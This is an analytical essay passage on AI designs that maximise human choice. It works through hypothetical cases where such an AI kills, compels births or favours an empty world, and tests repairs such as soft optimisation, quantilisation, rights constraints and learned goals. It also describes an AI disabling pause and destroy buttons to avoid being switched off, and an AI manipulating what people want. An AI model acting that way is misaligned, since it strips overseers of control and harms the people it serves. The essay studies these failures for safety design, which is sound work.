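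Cannell thinks an empowering AI might aim to move human minds onto computers, which would raise a question about identity. Suppose the process destroys the brain and produces a program with the same memories. If the AI regards the program as the same person, now with 30 bits of choice instead of 20, it will favour the procedure. If it regards the program as someone new, it will regard the procedure as killing the original person. No measure of choice could settle which view is right, because the disagreement isn't about how many options anyone has.

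Copying makes the difficulty worse. An AI that sums bits could run a thousand copies of a program that scores 30 bits, for a total of 30,000. If identical copies count as one person, the total is 30, but small differences in their memories might make them a thousand people again. The designer needs a rule for telling people apart, just as the example of buses in two colours required a rule for telling options apart.

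## Limits on what the AI may do to raise the score

Every formula discussed so far can lead an AI to do something terrible. A designer might keep the formula but restrict how the AI acts on it. The AI could favour high-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one, preserve people's choices instead of increasing them, or respect fixed rights whatever the score. It could also learn people's goals and give them extra weight.

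Three earlier cases are useful tests of the repairs. In the first, 1,001 people have 20 bits each, and the AI can kill one of them to give each of the others 0.1 bits more. In the second, it can force two people to become parents, so that they lose 728 bits and their child gets 741. In the third, it uses the score weighted towards the worst-off and counts only the living, so an empty world scores highest. No published source applies the repairs to these cases, and the calculations below are illustrations.

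### Favouring high scores without always choosing the highest

In Heitzig and Potham's design, the AI chooses an action that scores Δ bits lower than another at odds of 2^(−βΔ) to 1. Here β measures how strongly the AI favours high scores, whereas in the menu example it measured how reliably a person chooses. With β = 5, the odds are 1 to 32 if the action is one bit worse and 1 to 1,024 if it is two bits worse. At β = 0, the AI picks at random.

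This kind of softness is a precaution against Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about when it is optimised hard. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can know in advance at what point a measure will fail, so designers should limit how hard a general-purpose AI optimises. Cautious testing may also miss the problem because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, some of these failures barely appear until optimisation is powerful. These are good reasons to keep β low, but they don't determine what its value should be. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that researchers have not tested most methods of limited optimisation in frontier systems.

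Softness does not protect people where killing them scores higher. In the first case, an AI that sums bits gains 80 bits by killing, so with β = 5 the odds in favour of killing are 2^400 to 1. Compelling the birth gains about 12 bits, so the odds in favour of doing so are more than 2^60 to 1. In the third case, killing 8.2 billion people after one year raised the long-term score by 6.6 bits, so the odds in favour are about ten billion to one. Lowering β brings all these odds closer to even, but never below even.

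*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) discusses the hypothesis that an AI pursuing virtually any goal to the extreme would cause human extinction. The paper takes no position on whether this is true. If it is, limiting how far an AI pursues its goal might keep people safe. But when the score is highest in a world without people, even a slight preference for high scores pushes the AI towards causing human extinction.

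Softness can also make the AI likely to kill someone even when killing lowers the score. Suppose the AI keeps the dead on its list at 0 bits and has only two actions, killing a woman, which benefits nobody, and sparing her. In a village of 1,000 people with 20 bits each, her death lowers the present score by about 10 bits, so with β = 5 the odds of the killing are about one in a quadrillion. In a population of 8.2 billion, her death lowers the score by less than 0.0002 bits, and the AI kills her 49.98 per cent of the time. Bringing the odds down to one in a million would take a β of about 108,000, and then the AI would almost never take an action even a thousandth of a bit worse than the best. An AI that sums bits is much safer in this case, because her death lowers its score by 20 bits whatever the size of the population.

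The AI's choice also depends on how its actions are listed. With β = 5, if 32 actions each score one bit less than the best, the AI is as likely to choose from those 32 as to choose the best action. Listing the same poisoning separately for 32 colours of cup therefore makes a poisoning 32 times as likely. The same problem arose with the red and blue buses, but there it affected the person's options rather than the AI's.

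An earlier method, quantilisation, avoids some of these problems by starting from a distribution of actions that people trust. For example, an AI might choose at random from the best-scoring 1 per cent of the actions careful officials would take. No action can then be more than 100 times as likely as it was among the officials. If they would kill once in a billion cases, the AI would kill at most once in ten million, however well killing scored. The same limit applies to forcing parenthood or removing everyone. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains a rotten one, but raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. The limit also weakens over a long plan. If each of ten steps can become 100 times as likely, the whole plan can become 10^20 times as likely.

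### Preserving choice instead of increasing it

An AI that only had to preserve people's choices would have no reason to kill or compel anyone for the sake of a higher score. Heitzig and Potham suggest that such an AI could help its user with ordinary tasks, provided that aggregate human power does not fall in the long run. In their formula, an action is permissible if the expected long-term score afterwards is at least as good as if today's aggregate power lasted forever. With the parameters for time and uncertainty at 1, this means

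expected sum over future years of γ^t × 2^(−P) ≤ 2^(−P today) / (1 − γ)

For 1,000 people with 20 bits each and γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is about 0.095. If the dead stay on the list at 0 bits, a single death adds almost 1 to the sum every year from then on. Even if everyone else became all-powerful, the AI would have to prevent every death for about 690 years, so it would have no permissible action from the start. Heitzig and Potham warn that a constraint of this kind might be impossible to satisfy.

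If only the living count, an empty world satisfies the constraint because the left-hand side is zero. The constraint doesn't require the AI to kill everyone, but it wouldn't stop it from doing so if that made the assigned task easier. It would also let the AI kill one person for the benefit of others. A birth, however, would violate the constraint. A baby with 1 bit in her first year adds a half to the sum, more than five times the limit, so the AI would have to prevent births in this village.

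Requiring instead that the sum of bits not fall rules out the empty world. It permits the sacrifice and the compelled birth, but the AI has no duty to carry out either. If the population is shrinking, however, the AI would have to make people freer or raise the number of births, by force if nothing else worked.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, give a different reason for preservation. They worry that an AI that does what people intend may also change what they intend, and that people can go on feeling in control after they have lost it. In one of their simulations, a person repeatedly chose among four actions with equal long-run value, while an AI slightly raised the value of whichever action it recommended. The person came to favour a single action, even though the AI's influence was only 1/200 as strong as the random fluctuations in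 value. This is a very simple model of human choice, but it shows how small nudges can add up when nothing in the AI's objective counteracts them.

Mitelut and colleagues conclude that an AI should evaluate human agency separately from the reward it pursues. Their formula adds up the value of every goal that each person can still achieve, and multiplies the value of any goal that has declined by a penalty factor. If the factor is 0.1, a goal that falls from 10 to 5 counts as 0.5. A goal that falls to zero counts as zero whatever the factor, so the formula adds no extra penalty for death, which ends a person's goals. If each bit counts as one unit of value, the AI still kills in the first case, because killing scores 20,100 and not killing scores 20,020.

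A designer could correct this by subtracting λ for every bit that someone loses, on top of the loss itself. The AI would then refuse the first killing if λ was above 4. If a million people stood to gain 0.1 bits each, λ would have to be about 5,000. A λ of 0.02 is enough to rule out the compelled birth, because the parents lose nearly as much as the child gains. If the parents lost a tenth as much, λ would have to be above 9.

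Mitelut and colleagues allow for a penalty so high that no gain can make up for a loss. Taken literally, this would stop the AI from doing almost anything, since most actions take some option away from somebody. They also expect that calculating everyone's future agency would take a great deal of computation. As a practical substitute, they suggest that the AI check its actions against agreed rights, such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

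### Rights that the score cannot override

A designer could write such a check to minimise violations of rights or to make the AI respect rights as constraints on its own actions, a distinction the philosopher Robert Nozick drew in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). An AI that minimised violations would murder one person to prevent five murders, while an AI that respected the right to life as a constraint would refuse, even if other people then committed the five murders.

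When Heitzig and Potham appeal to minimal individual rights, they cite *Individual Rights and Social Evaluation* (1996), by the economists Pattanaik and Suzumura. Pattanaik and Suzumura model rights as game forms, which specify what each person may do and what follows from each combination of actions. They then consider how people rank pairs of an outcome and the procedure that led to it. Suppose Ada is dead and everyone else has the same options as before. The worst-off-weighted score is the same whether she fell off a ladder or the AI pushed her, but someone who ranks pairs can object to the AI pushing her. A ban on killing fits this approach well, because the designer removes killing from the AI's possible actions before the AI calculates any score. But the approach relies on people's preferences, which an AI that maximised choice was supposed to do without.

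Another possibility is to guarantee everyone a minimum amount of choice. Long and Martinet (2016) treat limits on measurable quantities as minimal rights for every generation, and set the levels of these rights partly by how much welfare would be lost in guaranteeing them. An AI might similarly have to keep every living person above 10 bits of choice. But a world with no people satisfies this rule, and an AI could also satisfy it by removing everyone below 10 bits.

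A ban on killing prevents that. It also blocks the sacrifice in the first case and would stop the AI from killing one person to save five. Preventing forced parenthood requires a separate ban, which would still allow the AI to campaign for larger families. In the third case, the two bans stop the AI from emptying the world by force but don't remove its incentive to empty it. Each death that harms nobody else still raises the score, so the AI gains by leaving a heart attack untreated. It also gains by discouraging births until the last person dies of old age. A duty to rescue people would help, but the AI can't rescue everyone, so the designer would again have to decide whose life has priority.

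A ban must also deal with risk. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, points out that almost every action has some chance of causing serious harm, so an AI that had to avoid any such chance could do nothing. Banning only actions whose risk exceeds a threshold lets the AI act, but gives no guidance when every option exceeds the threshold, for example if the AI must choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing extinction. Risks below the threshold also add up. An AI that took a billion actions, each with a one in a million chance of killing someone, would cause about 1,000 deaths.

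If these rules fail, people may want to switch the AI off. Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI that can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. It usually disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. In their numerical example, a person has 100 bits with the AI's help and 90 without it. When there is a real chance that she would destroy the AI, it enables at most the pause button, and it does that only if the chance that she pauses it at each step is below about 1 in 11. The AI would therefore disable the pause button for the people most likely to use it, unless the designer gave people the right to switch it off.

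They also expect the AI to make binding commitments, since people can plan better when they know how it will behave. But in the one-person model where they prove this, the AI commits to what it would have done anyway. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect the AI to promise to spare someone whose death would raise the score.

### When duties favour extinction

A designer could go beyond a few bans and give the AI a full moral theory based on duties. D'Alessandro argues that several popular theories of this kind could themselves favour human extinction. In many of them, the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for giving benefits. Having a child both harms and benefits the child, since every life contains pain as well as pleasure. If harms count ten times as much as benefits, and a typical life contains five times as much good as bad, then having children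 is wrong.

The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill extend this reasoning to nearly everything people do. Even a drive to the shops can affect who is born, so the driver helps to cause all the harms that those people later suffer or inflict. They conclude that these theories require people to do as little as possible. They present this "paralysis argument" as a challenge to the theories, not as advice.

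An AI with such duties might not kill anyone. On the most common view, duties govern an agent's own acts, so the AI would have no duty to stop other people from having children. D'Alessandro describes two ways it could still threaten humanity. First, it might expect people to use it, or a later version of it, to create vast numbers of digital minds or settle other galaxies. Disabling about 10^10 people now could seem justified if it prevented the AI from helping to create 10^23 or more. If its duties ruled out killing, it might sterilise everyone by nonlethal means. Second, it might also prefer other people to follow its rules, and so persuade a small group of leaders that births are wrong. Persuasion is hard to distinguish from manipulation when the persuader is far more skilled than its audience.

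D'Alessandro considers several replies to the paralysis argument and accepts one, from the philosopher Unruh, as the correct answer. Unruh's reply is that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when an act doesn't increase anyone's prior risk of harm, and a drive to the shops usually doesn't. It is less clear whether this reply also covers parents, who knowingly create someone who will suffer.

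A designer could instead count harms only twice as much as benefits, which might permit most births. D'Alessandro worries that a theory this close to weighing good against bad is no longer really based on duties. Adding safety duties that override all the others could produce a contradiction if the AI's basic duties required it to oppose births and the safety duties forbade this. Theories based on self-ownership may avoid the problem, because creating a child doesn't obviously use the child without her consent, though some of their supporters also oppose procreation.

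The argument is much weaker against an AI with only a few specific bans. Rules against killing and forced parenthood don't require the AI to avoid creating people who will suffer. But a more general rule, such as "never cause anyone to lose an option", would bring the problem back, because everyone who is born eventually dies.

### Giving weight to what people want

The remaining repair is Heitzig and Potham's compromise, in which the AI learns which goals people are likely to have and gives those goals extra weight. A designer could adjust how quickly the AI learns and forgets to place it anywhere between an AI that only empowers people and an ordinary assistant.

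Suppose Ada can go through any of eight doors, each a possible goal, and the AI has learned that she wants the third. The weights on the eight goals always add up to 8. In the middle column, half of this weight is spread evenly and the other half is on the third door.

| What the AI does | All goals count equally | Half the weight is on her goal | Only her goal counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves every door open | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
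| Locks the door she wants | 2.81 bits | 1.81 bits | Minus infinity |
| Locks the other seven | 0 bits | 2.17 bits | 3 bits |

If all eight doors have equal weight, the AI would rather lock the one a person wants to use than the other seven. Giving half the weight to her goal reverses this preference and makes the AI less likely to keep her in the hall to protect options she will never use. If only her goal counts, locking the other seven doors doesn't lower the score, even though she might change her mind.

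Learned goals help in the first test case if people object to killing. Suppose each of the 1,000 people who would benefit has the goal that nobody is killed for their sake. If this goal has more than about 5.4 per cent of each person's weight, an AI that sums bits will spare the victim. This holds even if the killing would be secret, because the measure depends on what happens rather than on what people believe. But if the others hate the victim, their goals could add to the reasons for killing her.

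The second case shows that a person's wishes may give her little protection. Suppose half the weight in a woman's score is on remaining childless. If she has a child, she loses 1 bit a year, or about 45 bits over 60 years, while the child gains 741 bits. Even if the goal has 99.9 per cent of the weight, she loses only about 450 bits. An AI that sums bits would still compel the birth if nobody else lost by it.

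In the third case, learned goals make no difference, because the wish for humanity to survive drops out of the score when the people who hold it die. The AI would have to keep counting their goals after their deaths, which it could do by keeping a list of everyone alive at the start. Their grandchildren's survival would then add to their part of the score.

This repair gives up part of the original appeal, which was that the AI would not have to learn what anyone wants. A small amount of learning may be worth that loss. But the more weight the AI gives to learned goals, the more it gains by steering people towards goals that are easy to satisfy. If it persuaded Ada to want a door that was already open, it could raise her score without doing anything for her. In the simulation with four equally good actions, even very weak influence narrowed a person's choices.

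A commenter on the online summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* argues that the paper treats agency as too separate from other values. People want to have several good options, so an AI that learned their values would also learn to preserve their choices. The reply is that human values are flexible, so agency needs priority, probably outside ordinary optimisation. If the commenter is right and the AI learns values accurately, a separate count of options is largely unnecessary. The reply is more convincing for an AI that can influence the values it is learning, because people who have lost their choices may also have learned not to want them.
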